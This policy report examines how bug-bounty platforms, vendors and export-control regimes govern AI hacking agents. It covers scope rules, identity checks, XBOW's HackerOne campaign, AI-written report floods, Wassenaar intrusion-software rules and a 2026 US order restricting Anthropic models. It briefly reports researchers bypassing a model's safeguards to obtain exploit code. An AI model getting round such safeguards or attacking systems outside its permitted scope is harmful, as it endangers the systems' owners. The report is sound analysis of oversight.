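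A hosted agent is safe from copying only while the vendor keeps its code secure. If hackers stole the code, they could share it as criminals shared Cobalt Strike. They would still need an AI model to run it, so a vendor that had trained its own model could limit the damage by keeping it in a separate system.

This history is less encouraging for open-source agents. Fortra could argue that criminals had no right to copy its software, but that claim would be much harder to make for an agent whose licence lets anyone copy it. Investigators would also lose a useful clue. Recorded Future notes that it is sometimes impossible to tell a tester's Cobalt Strike server from a criminal's unless the copy is unlicensed, which it treats as a sign of crime. Vetted sales had failed to keep the program away from criminals, but they helped investigators recognise some of the criminals' servers. With a free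 agent, police would need evidence of what the server's operator had attacked.

Old copies of an agent may also stay useful for longer. Defenders learn to recognise old versions of a program like Cobalt Strike, so criminals have to keep modifying them or find a newer one. An agent like ARTEX gets much of its ability from the model its user connects to it. If the user connects a better model in 2027, a copy saved in 2026 could become better at hacking without any change to its code.

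## How do bug-bounty platforms decide who may attack what?

In a bug-bounty programme, an organisation publishes a list of its systems that outsiders may attack, sets rules for the attacks, and pays for the weaknesses people report. A vulnerability disclosure programme works much the same way but often pays nothing. Many organisations run their programmes through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host the rules, receive the reports and handle the payments.

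A bug-bounty programme starts with the target's owner inviting people to test. The platform therefore doesn't have to work out whether the owner has agreed to an attack, as a vendor of hacking agents does, and nobody has to post a token in the domain's DNS records. The tester's identity also matters less, and platforms have traditionally let people work under pseudonyms.

A bug-bounty platform lists the sites that testers may attack and relies on them to report what they find. A criminal can use the same list to attack a site without reporting the findings. The platform normally wouldn't know, because testers can work from their own computers. Most of its checks on people therefore apply when someone wants to submit a report or collect a payment.

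### Open sign-up and screened teams

Under HackerOne's terms, in force since May, testers may still use a pseudonym, but to receive a reward they must give HackerOne their name, home address, nationality and an identity document, plus a tax number if they have one (HackerOne, 2026). If they refuse, HackerOne may give the reward to charity. Testers must also comply with US, UK and EU sanctions and export controls.

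HackerOne now also checks a tester's identity before they can report anything to a paid programme. HackerOne's *ID Verification* explains that a company called Veriff examines a physical government ID and may ask for a selfie. Approval lasts 12 months, and each person can verify only one profile. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, but they can still report to disclosure programmes, which need no ID check.

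Bugcrowd introduced a similar rule in May 2026. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, the system blocks an ID that already belongs to another account, even if that account is banned.

HackerOne introduced identity checks to reduce poor reports and handle good ones faster, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Bugcrowd's reason was that people had been opening new accounts to get round its penalties. Neither platform gave attacks on its customers as the reason. Their experience is therefore better evidence that identity checks help enforce bans than that they keep criminals out.

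For organisations that want to know more about their testers, HackerOne offers a group called Clear, whose members have passed a criminal background check. Candidates also need a good record on the platform, including at least $15,000 in lifetime rewards, according to HackerOne's *Background Checks*. The rewards requirement means a criminal would have to do a lot of legitimate work before joining, but it also delays talented newcomers.

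HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) also set separate rules for companies. A company must declare that it is a company, give its legal name and list the people who use its account. At least one authorised representative must verify their identity every year. A company that tests on behalf of a client must tell HackerOne. These rules would apply to a vendor that enters its hacking agent in bounty programmes.

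Synack screens everyone before they can test. It lists six steps: a résumé review, a waiting list, a hacking test, an interview, background and identity checks, and training. Some professional certificates let applicants skip early steps, but not the interview or background check. Synack has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, according to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*.

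Synack also routes its testers' traffic through its own network, where it records everything and can stop a test at the push of a button. This gives Synack the kind of control that a vendor has over a hosted hacking agent.

| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Synack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Anyone whose registration HackerOne approves | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms | Applicants who pass the screening |
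| Identity check | Every year, for reporting to paid programmes | Once, for reporting to managed bounty programmes | Before joining |
| Criminal background check | For Clear members | For some testers | For everyone |
| Checks before payment | Identity, address, nationality and tax details | May include identity and tax details | Not described in the screening steps |
| Monitored connection | Not required by the general rules | Not required by the general rules | Required |
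| Usual response to testing outside the scope | A message at first, and a permanent ban at the sixth offence | One penalty point, and a ban at five | Synack can stop the test and remove the tester |

### Penalties for leaving the scope

Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* allow testing only on the systems in a programme's list of targets. A tester who notices a target slowing down must immediately stop all automated tools.

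Under Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards*, a researcher gets one penalty point for testing outside the scope. Four points lead to a suspension and five to a ban, but minor offences normally stop counting after 12 months.

HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* treats testing that breaks a programme's rules as unsafe. A first offence usually brings an educational message, and a permanent ban comes only at the sixth. HackerOne is much stricter with people who submit poor reports on a large scale, who get a final warning for the first offence and a permanent ban for the third. It can impose heavier penalties in serious cases.

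These scales suit a person who misreads a rule and attacks one wrong server, but they work less well for a hacking agent, which could attack hundreds before anyone sends the first message. A vendor that borrowed the platforms' rules would need to stop the agent at once and decide afterwards whether the customer was at fault.

### Safe harbour and the 2022 Justice Department policy

Many programmes also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. GitHub says in its *Rules of Engagement* that it considers such research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other computer-use laws. Those laws depend on whether access was authorised, so the statement also gives testers a legal defence.

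An owner can make this promise only for itself. CodeAI, the education organisation behind code.org, warns that its safe harbour covers only legal claims it controls and does not bind independent third parties. If a tester follows a flaw from an organisation's website into the hosting company's systems, the hosting company can still sue or complain to the police.

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers only researchers who accessed a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, tried to avoid harm, and used the findings mainly to improve security. It can therefore protect someone who tested a system without the owner's permission, which a safe harbour cannot do.

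The department said, for example, that someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research. All federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing charges under the Act, according to Legal News (2022). If the specialists advise against charges, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General and may need approval to go ahead.

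The Justice Department's CFAA charging policy doesn't affect civil lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. The department can change the policy without a vote in Congress, and the 2022 announcement is now in an online archive with a warning that it may be out of date.

Suppose an American tester's hacking agent strays from a bounty target onto a British company's server. The bounty's safe harbour doesn't cover the British company, and the US policy doesn't apply to British prosecutors. The tester may have a defence to the basic UK offence, but that might not prevent a lawsuit.

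### XBOW's climb up the rankings

In 2025 XBOW entered its hacking agent in HackerOne's programmes to test it against live systems. The agent reached first place in the US ranking. By August it was first worldwide for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the agent produced nearly 1,060 submissions. At the time, owners had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as informative (no action needed) and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were waiting for a decision.

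Programme owners had fixed or accepted only about 41% of XBOW's submissions, according to its own figures. That doesn't support XBOW's claim that owners had confirmed every submission as a real problem. Some of the others were probably real, since a duplicate can describe a genuine flaw that somebody else reported first. XBOW says many of the reports marked "informative" fell under programme exclusions, such as flaws in third-party software.

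CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* describes staff guiding XBOW's system at the start and validating its findings at the end. HackerOne required that final review, which protected companies from false reports. It could not prevent an attack on the wrong system, because it took place after the agent had attacked.

XBOW also had trouble with permissions. Programmes write their rules differently, so XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn the rules into a list of targets. One programme removed XBOW because the programme's rules did not allow automatic scanners.

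HackerOne's rules on such agents have changed little since then. Its *Welcome, Hackbots* said that agents must not operate fully autonomously "yet". The current code of conduct has the same rule without that word. A person must investigate and confirm each finding before submitting it, and is responsible for whatever the agent does.

Each programme can set tighter limits. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an AI testing tool, notes that if a programme bans automated tools, running a scanner breaks HackerOne's code even when the scanner finds a real flaw. Bugcrowd requires people to review AI-assisted reports by hand and to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, each time they submit one. GitHub is more relaxed about tools and judges the quality of the work, according to its *Raising the bar*.

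HackerOne also changed its rankings to list individuals separately from groups that use AI, according to its *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Waisman wrote that XBOW would stop trying to rank first but would keep testing its most experimental capabilities on HackerOne before they reached customers. Owners who publish a bounty have agreed to have their systems attacked, but some may not have expected those systems to be used to test a commercial product.

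In March 2026 Bugcrowd said it had traced some accounts to security organisations that were training AI systems on live targets. According to Bugcrowd, the organisations sent thin reports from several fake accounts and used its decisions to teach their systems which findings were valid. Bugcrowd said this broke its terms and that it would permanently ban the accounts involved.

### The flood of AI-written reports

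The number of reports in Bugcrowd's queues more than quadrupled in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from people using traditional methods. Many of the new reports contained little evidence and appeared to come from templates.

Paid programmes attract AI-written reports because sending them costs so little. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce and one in 100 earns a $500 reward. Someone who sends 100 reports makes a $400 profit. If checking each report takes half an hour, the recipients spend 50 hours to find one real flaw.

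The best-known bounty to close was the one for curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs inside a huge number of other products. It ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had tried milder measures first. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and shamed them publicly, which helped only a little.

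The curl project also left HackerOne and took reports on GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called that move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the rewards.

The poor reports then largely disappeared, but the total number of reports rose, which Stenberg (2026) described in *High-Quality Chaos* as "higher volume, higher quality". Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were sending guesses, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from each.

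By October, curl was receiving about 10 reports a day at its busiest and had 13 confirmed flaws waiting for publication. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that AI-assisted reports were now usually correct but too wordy, and that the project could not responsibly ignore them.

On 26 October curl began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers were overloaded and wanted more people to help. More than 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity. Attackers can now read about minor flaws before curl has fixed them, but the project can reserve its private channel for more serious ones.

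OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) records that some other organisations have suspended their programmes. Not every closure was due to AI. Node.js, a project that makes software for running web servers, stopped paying rewards because it lost funding, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. It also introduced a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of how often a person's reports are valid.

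A score like that, or a cap on unreviewed reports, works better than an ID check against people who send bad reports under their own names. Neither would have solved curl's later problem, because most of the later reports were correct.

### Could an agent confirm permission by itself?

XBOW's difficulties suggest that owners should publish their scopes in a standard format that software can read. An agent could then check for permission before each attack, and a vendor would not have to take the customer's word for it.

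GitHub's bug bounty shows why the format would need more than a list of domains. Suppose an agent testing GitHub finds a site at example.github.com.

1. The name ends in github.com, so a simple rule would let the agent attack it. But GitHub warns that other companies operate some of its subdomains and that testers should leave those alone.
2. GitHub allows tests only on sites "you know to be operated by GitHub" and that are in scope. The agent might find that the site runs on a rented cloud server, which would be consistent with either GitHub or a contractor. GitHub's logo on the page would not settle it either.
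3. GitHub can end the programme whenever it likes. An agent that relies on a copy of the rules from last month may no longer have permission.
4. GitHub cannot reward anyone who lives in a country or region under US sanctions. That rule concerns payment, and leaves open whether such a person may test for free.

The XBOW system that collected targets on HackerOne expanded its list of subdomains automatically. On GitHub's programme, that step could have added another company's site. A careful human tester would ask GitHub about such a site or skip it, and an agent should do the same.

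A better format would list each permitted system, each exception, the allowed methods, the maximum rate of requests, who may take part and when the permission ends. The owner could publish the list on the target itself or sign it digitally to prevent forgery. The agent would fetch a new copy before each test and treat anything not listed as forbidden.

Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects already uses a simple version of this idea. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), a curl maintainer enrolled the project in October 2026 by proposing a change to the scanner's public code repository. Anyone could see who had made the request. On 5 November, Anthropic sent curl a report of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. The scanner examines source code on Anthropic's machines, so scanning a project without permission would do far less harm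 than attacking a live website without permission.

Even a perfect list of permitted targets would not reveal what a user plans to do with the results. Someone who wants to rob a company with a public bounty could use a hosted agent to test it, and the agent would correctly find that the company allows testing. The vendor could reduce this risk by sending the company each finding as soon as the user receives it. The user would then have to exploit the flaw before the company fixed it, and the company would know which vendor to ask for the user's name.

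HackerOne's terms could also prevent a hosted agent from reading the scope of an invitation-only programme. Without permission, companies may not scrape HackerOne's content or put non-public programme details into outside AI tools. HackerOne could solve this by offering vendors an official feed that shows only whether a particular user may test a particular system.

Most organisations that buy a penetration test don't run a bug bounty and may not want to invite strangers to attack them. A private domain check is still the simpler way for them to show permission.

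## What do export controls on intrusion software require, and do they reach AI agents?

Export-control laws require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In 2013, a group of countries agreed to add some hacking software to their shared list of controlled items. These laws come closer than most to requiring sellers of hacking tools to find out who the buyer is. But they mainly concern the buyer's country and whether the buyer is a government, and they largely don't cover hosted or free AI agents.

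### What the 2013 entries cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the US, the UK, Russia and most EU members, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It cannot enforce the lists. Each member writes its own law and decides which licences to grant. China and Israel are not members, although Israel largely follows the lists.

The 2013 entries concern "intrusion software", defined as software that meets two conditions. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox that isolates untrusted code. Second, it must extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

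The entries cover products that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists* gives two reasons for this exclusion: every piece of intrusion software is different, and controlling it could make any infected device an export violation. For example, a victim who flew abroad with an infected laptop might break the law.

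In Cobalt Strike, the program that a tester plants on a target's machine, called Beacon, may be intrusion software, but the entries cover the kind of program that creates Beacon and sends it commands. A hacking agent that writes an exploit, launches it and acts on the result does a job similar to that controlling program's, though nobody had such agents in mind when the entries were agreed in 2013.

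### Why security researchers objected

People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy website, that they wanted to curb the trade in systems for spreading intrusion software, including commercial surveillance programs, and did not mean to restrict exploits that researchers use for legitimate work. But the entry on technical knowledge was broad. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) observe in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the entries implicitly covered software vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

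The US proposal made the problem worse. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed to require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and applicants would have had to submit a letter explaining the product's technical capabilities. An American who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to explain it to that company, and a multinational might have needed one to discuss a flaw with its own staff abroad. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

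The US government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members. In 2017 they agreed to three changes:

- The entries now cover "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the original wording about operating it and communicating with it.
- The entry on technical knowledge no longer covers information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
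- The software entry no longer covers products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

The second change covers disclosure only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair. It doesn't cover two researchers who swap exploit-writing techniques out of curiosity, though their work may fall outside the rules for another reason, for example because they intend to publish it.

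### How the US rule works

The US adopted the revised entries in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. Crowell & Moring's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule* gives Cobalt Strike as an example of software that ransomware attackers were abusing. The rule created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets companies make many sales without applying for a licence. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific", so a vendor has to work through several questions for each sale.

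The vendor first has to determine whether the rule covers its product. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the rule covers tools specially designed to launch exploits or other malware that meets the definition of intrusion software, but not scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. If the product also encrypts data or cracks passwords, older encryption rules usually apply instead, with their own licence exception. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) reports that this exception has had the same limit on misuse as ACE since May 2022, a change meant to close a potential loophole.

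If the product falls under the intrusion-software entries, three tests decide whether the vendor can use ACE.

**Destination.** ACE does not cover exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. For countries that the US treats as national-security concerns or places under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, ACE covers only some private buyers. Banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies qualify. Other private buyers there qualify only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

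Sales to **government end users** in a wider group of countries generally require a licence. The group includes some countries where private companies can buy freely, such as Saudi Arabia. "Government" includes local agencies and anyone acting on their behalf, so a consultant who works for a ministry may count. In the Bureau's example, a trainer who shows controlled tools to a corporate partner's security staff needs a licence if officials from a restricted country also attend.

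**Knowledge of misuse.** A vendor cannot use ACE if it "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the product to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. This test applies to every destination and is the only one that concerns the target, but the vendor does not have to check each target. Under US guidance, exporters also must not deliberately avoid learning bad news about a customer.

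The table shows how these tests apply to a US vendor of a self-hosted agent, assuming that the intrusion-software entries cover the agent and that the vendor has no reason to suspect misuse.

| Buyer | Does ACE cover the sale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker in Germany | Yes | Private buyer in a less restricted country |
| Private company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | The limit there applies to government buyers |
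| Ministry in Saudi Arabia | No | Government end user |
| Private bank in China | Yes | Banks receive favourable treatment |
| Carmaker in China | Perhaps | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Police force in China | No | Government end user |
| Anyone in Iran | No | Embargoed country |

The Chinese carmaker is the hardest case. The Bureau lists corporate security teams among those who may be responsible for fixing flaws, but it also says that intending to improve a customer's security is not enough by itself. A vendor would need to know who at the carmaker will use the agent and why, or apply for a licence.

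### How the EU differs

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, took effect in September 2021. It includes the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, and national authorities decide on export licences.

The regulation also lets authorities control cyber-surveillance products that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

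This provision is aimed at spyware and covers products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, while a typical hacking agent looks for weaknesses in a company's website. A criminal who used the agent to steal card numbers would do serious harm, but probably not the kind this provision addresses. The vendor would have to check whether the ordinary control list covers the agent.

### A self-hosted agent sold abroad

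A US vendor that sends a copy of its agent to a customer abroad is clearly exporting it. If the code is not public and the entries cover the agent, the table gives the likely answer. A human tester who only carries the software on a laptop to a client abroad can usually rely on a separate exception for tools of the trade.

The entries are less clear about which agents they cover. The Bureau says they exclude a penetration-testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, but the definition also includes software that defeats protective measures. An agent might not be designed to avoid detection but still write exploits that break out of a sandbox. The agent appears exempt under the Bureau's shorter explanation, but those exploits seem to meet the definition, which a careful vendor would follow.

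The phrase "specially designed" is also hard to apply to agents, because much of an agent's skill comes from a general AI model that was not built for hacking. An agent with instructions and tools for writing exploits probably still meets the test. Cairn might not, because it is a general problem-solving program. None of the 34 questions in the Bureau's guidance concerns AI.

### A hosted agent used from abroad

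In guidance on a similar question about human testers, the Bureau says that someone who runs penetration-testing software on a US server for a client abroad has not exported the software. It also says the rules cover goods, software and technology but not services. "Hacking" in the ordinary sense therefore falls outside the rules unless controlled software or technical data also crosses the border.

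When a foreign customer starts a test with a hosted agent, the software stays on the vendor's server. By the same reasoning, a Chinese police force could use a hosted agent without the export licence it would need to download it. This difference makes some sense, because a vendor can shut off a hosted agent but cannot recall a downloaded copy.

Other laws could still stop the vendor, including sanctions and the separate US rules on arms exports, which do cover services. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over providing hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. They had worked on attacks for a foreign government, which is very different from testing a shop's website with its consent.

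Export controls may also apply to the agent's output. Under the Bureau's guidance, sending a customer a working exploit is not a controlled export, but sending a detailed explanation of how to develop it could be, unless the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw. If a customer in China falsely claimed to own a competitor's website and received such an explanation, the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would not apply, because the customer is not responsible for the site. The export rules do not require a domain check, but one would help a vendor show that it had sent the explanation to the right person.

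If the agent installs controlled software on a computer abroad before using it, the installation could also need a licence. The Bureau does not say how this applies to an agent that writes new tools on the target during a test.

### Published open-source code

The Bureau's guidance explicitly places published software outside the US export rules. A developer who posts an agent's code on a public website, with no limit on who may download it or pass it on, does not need a licence under the intrusion-software entries, and the tests for governments and misuse do not apply. Most known attackers used software published this way.

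It also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their code, because sending an unpublished agent to even one government agency abroad may require a licence, and publishing the agent removes that requirement. A vendor's private edition of an open-source agent can contain both published and unpublished code, and publishing the free part does not exempt the rest. Rapid7 made a similar distinction by requiring reviews for trials but not for its open-source framework.

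A rule that covered published code would be hard to enforce and would apply to a lot of research. Developers would have to predict who might download their code, and foreign developers could keep publishing. For a tool like ARTEX, a licence requirement would help only if it stopped the first release.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government briefly took a much broader view of what counts as an export. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the US from using either model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model.

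The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable.

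Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June the government let specified US organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

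Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which it sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

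The order's legal basis was uncertain. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into a hosted model never receives its source code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce might reply that a user can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The article doubts that argument, because US rules do not treat the release of a finished program inside the country as an export merely because someone could reconstruct its source code.

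Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools. That argument would better support restricting an answer that explains how to build an attack tool than banning all use of the model. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

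Vendors of hacking agents therefore have reason to treat the 2022 guidance with some caution. It still says that running testing software from a US server is not an export, but Commerce has shown that it may require a licence to use a hosted model. A vendor whose product relies on such a model could lose access within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality, which most sign-up checks do not establish.

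No permanent US rule on hacking-capable models has followed. The November 2026 rule on remote use of advanced chips also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled some model weights. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

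### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Officials said hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

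China's draft treats hosted use much as the US guidance of 2022 did. A company would be exporting technology if it installed a restricted model abroad for local use. It could get a nearly automatic permit to run the model in its own cloud abroad. Letting foreigners use the model through an app, an API or a web service would not count as exporting it.

The draft also excludes technology that developers have made public through open-source releases or academic papers. ARTEX's code was public when the draft appeared, so the draft offers no obvious way to restrict it. The draft would not stop attackers abroad from using a Chinese model through an API either, as VAPOR PANDA and the South Korean attacker did with DeepSeek.

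China collected comments until 15 November, but some duties already apply. Until the final list takes effect, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. They must state who will receive the technology, where it will go and what it is for.

### What enforcement has achieved

The best-known US action against sellers of hacking tools used the Entity List rather than the intrusion-software entries. The list names organisations that cannot receive US exports without a licence, and the Commerce Department added four companies to it in November 2021. Two of them, NSO Group and Candiru, both Israeli, had supplied spyware that governments used against journalists, activists and officials. Commerce said the other two, Positive Technologies of Russia and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy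 of Singapore, had traded in tools for breaking into computers.

Unlike a licence for hacking software, which controls what a company exports, an Entity List listing restricts what US suppliers can send to the listed company. It does not directly stop the company from selling its own products, but it can still harm the company financially. Within weeks of NSO's listing, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts.

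NSO kept its spyware working, though. In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found NSO's Pegasus on an employee's phone at a civil-society organisation in Washington. Positive Technologies, which did much of its business in Russia, began trading on the Moscow stock exchange a month after the US action. Such action seems to work best against companies that depend on American suppliers, investors or customers.

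Enforcement in Europe can take years. In 2016, three years after the Wassenaar entries, Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence and required it to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey in 2015 without a licence. By then, the company was already insolvent.

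Sellers can also move their business to another country. Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, worked through companies in several countries. The US added it to the Entity List in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in 2024, but Recorded Future found new Predator infrastructure later that year.

Individuals can bypass export licensing. Peter Williams, a former manager at the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets after selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker. Export officials had no application to review. Brute Ratel's seller similarly could not vet the people who received a leaked software licence.

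These cases do not show how many harmful sales the controls prevented. Governments rarely publish the applications they refuse, and a company that expects a refusal may never apply. Most of the cases also concern expensive spyware that a few companies sell to governments. A cheap hacking agent may have thousands of customers, most of them private, and officials could not review each sale with the same care.

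### The Pall Mall Process

Some governments have tried to agree on standards that go beyond the Wassenaar lists. The UK and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools and services. It covers "hacking-as-a-service", which the US export guidance largely leaves out, and involves companies and researchers as well as governments.

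In April 2025, more than 20 states backed a code of practice in Paris. It asks them to regulate the market for hacking tools, oversee their own use of these tools, consider suppliers' conduct when buying them, and protect legitimate security research. The code is voluntary, so a state can endorse it without changing its licensing rules, and a vendor does not break it by selling to an unsuitable customer.

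The organisers deferred guidance for industry. It could help vendors of hosted agents if it covered permission for each target. A vendor that sells only to private companies may never face the questions about human rights and state oversight that dominate the 2025 code.

Governments could give the code some force by refusing to buy from vendors that accept customers carelessly, so that those vendors have a commercial reason to improve. This would have little effect on vendors with no government customers, and none on people who release free tools.

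### Export controls and customer vetting

Export controls and customer vetting both require a seller to find out about a buyer, but the seller looks for different things.

| | US export controls on intrusion software | Vetting by the vendor of a hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The government | The vendor, or a model developer by contract |
| Who decides on a sale | The vendor, if an exception applies. Otherwise the government. | The vendor |
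| What the seller checks | The product, destination, type of buyer and signs of misuse | The customer's identity, business and record |
| Permission for each target | Not required, but the vendor must not ignore signs that it is missing | A separate domain check can establish control |
| After the sale | The government can prosecute or restrict later sales, but the customer keeps the copy | The vendor can monitor the agent and close the account |
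| Sales within one country | Usually outside the rules | Covered |

The last row matters for ordinary crime because an American who buys a self-hosted agent to attack an American company has not exported anything. The export tests therefore do not apply, but a vendor's own checks still would.

Export controls give vendors a stronger reason to check their customers than voluntary vetting does. A vendor that ignores the controls risks prosecution, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, whereas careless voluntary vetting may go unpunished and bring in more customers. Governments also have intelligence about foreign buyers that private companies lack. For example, an official might know that a Chinese consultancy with genuine clients also works for a security service, when the vendor can see only the clients.

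That advantage depends on asking the government, but under ACE the vendor decides for itself whether a sale qualifies, using what it knows about the buyer. The US government takes part in reviewing every applicant to Anthropic's most restricted tier, so in that respect the tier is closer to a licensing system than most sales under the export rule are.

Nationality is a poor substitute for the checks that vendors make. The June order treated a French hospital's security team the same as a foreign spy, while an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to distinguish users by nationality. The cloud-customer proposal also focused on foreigners, but it would at least have required providers to verify their identities.
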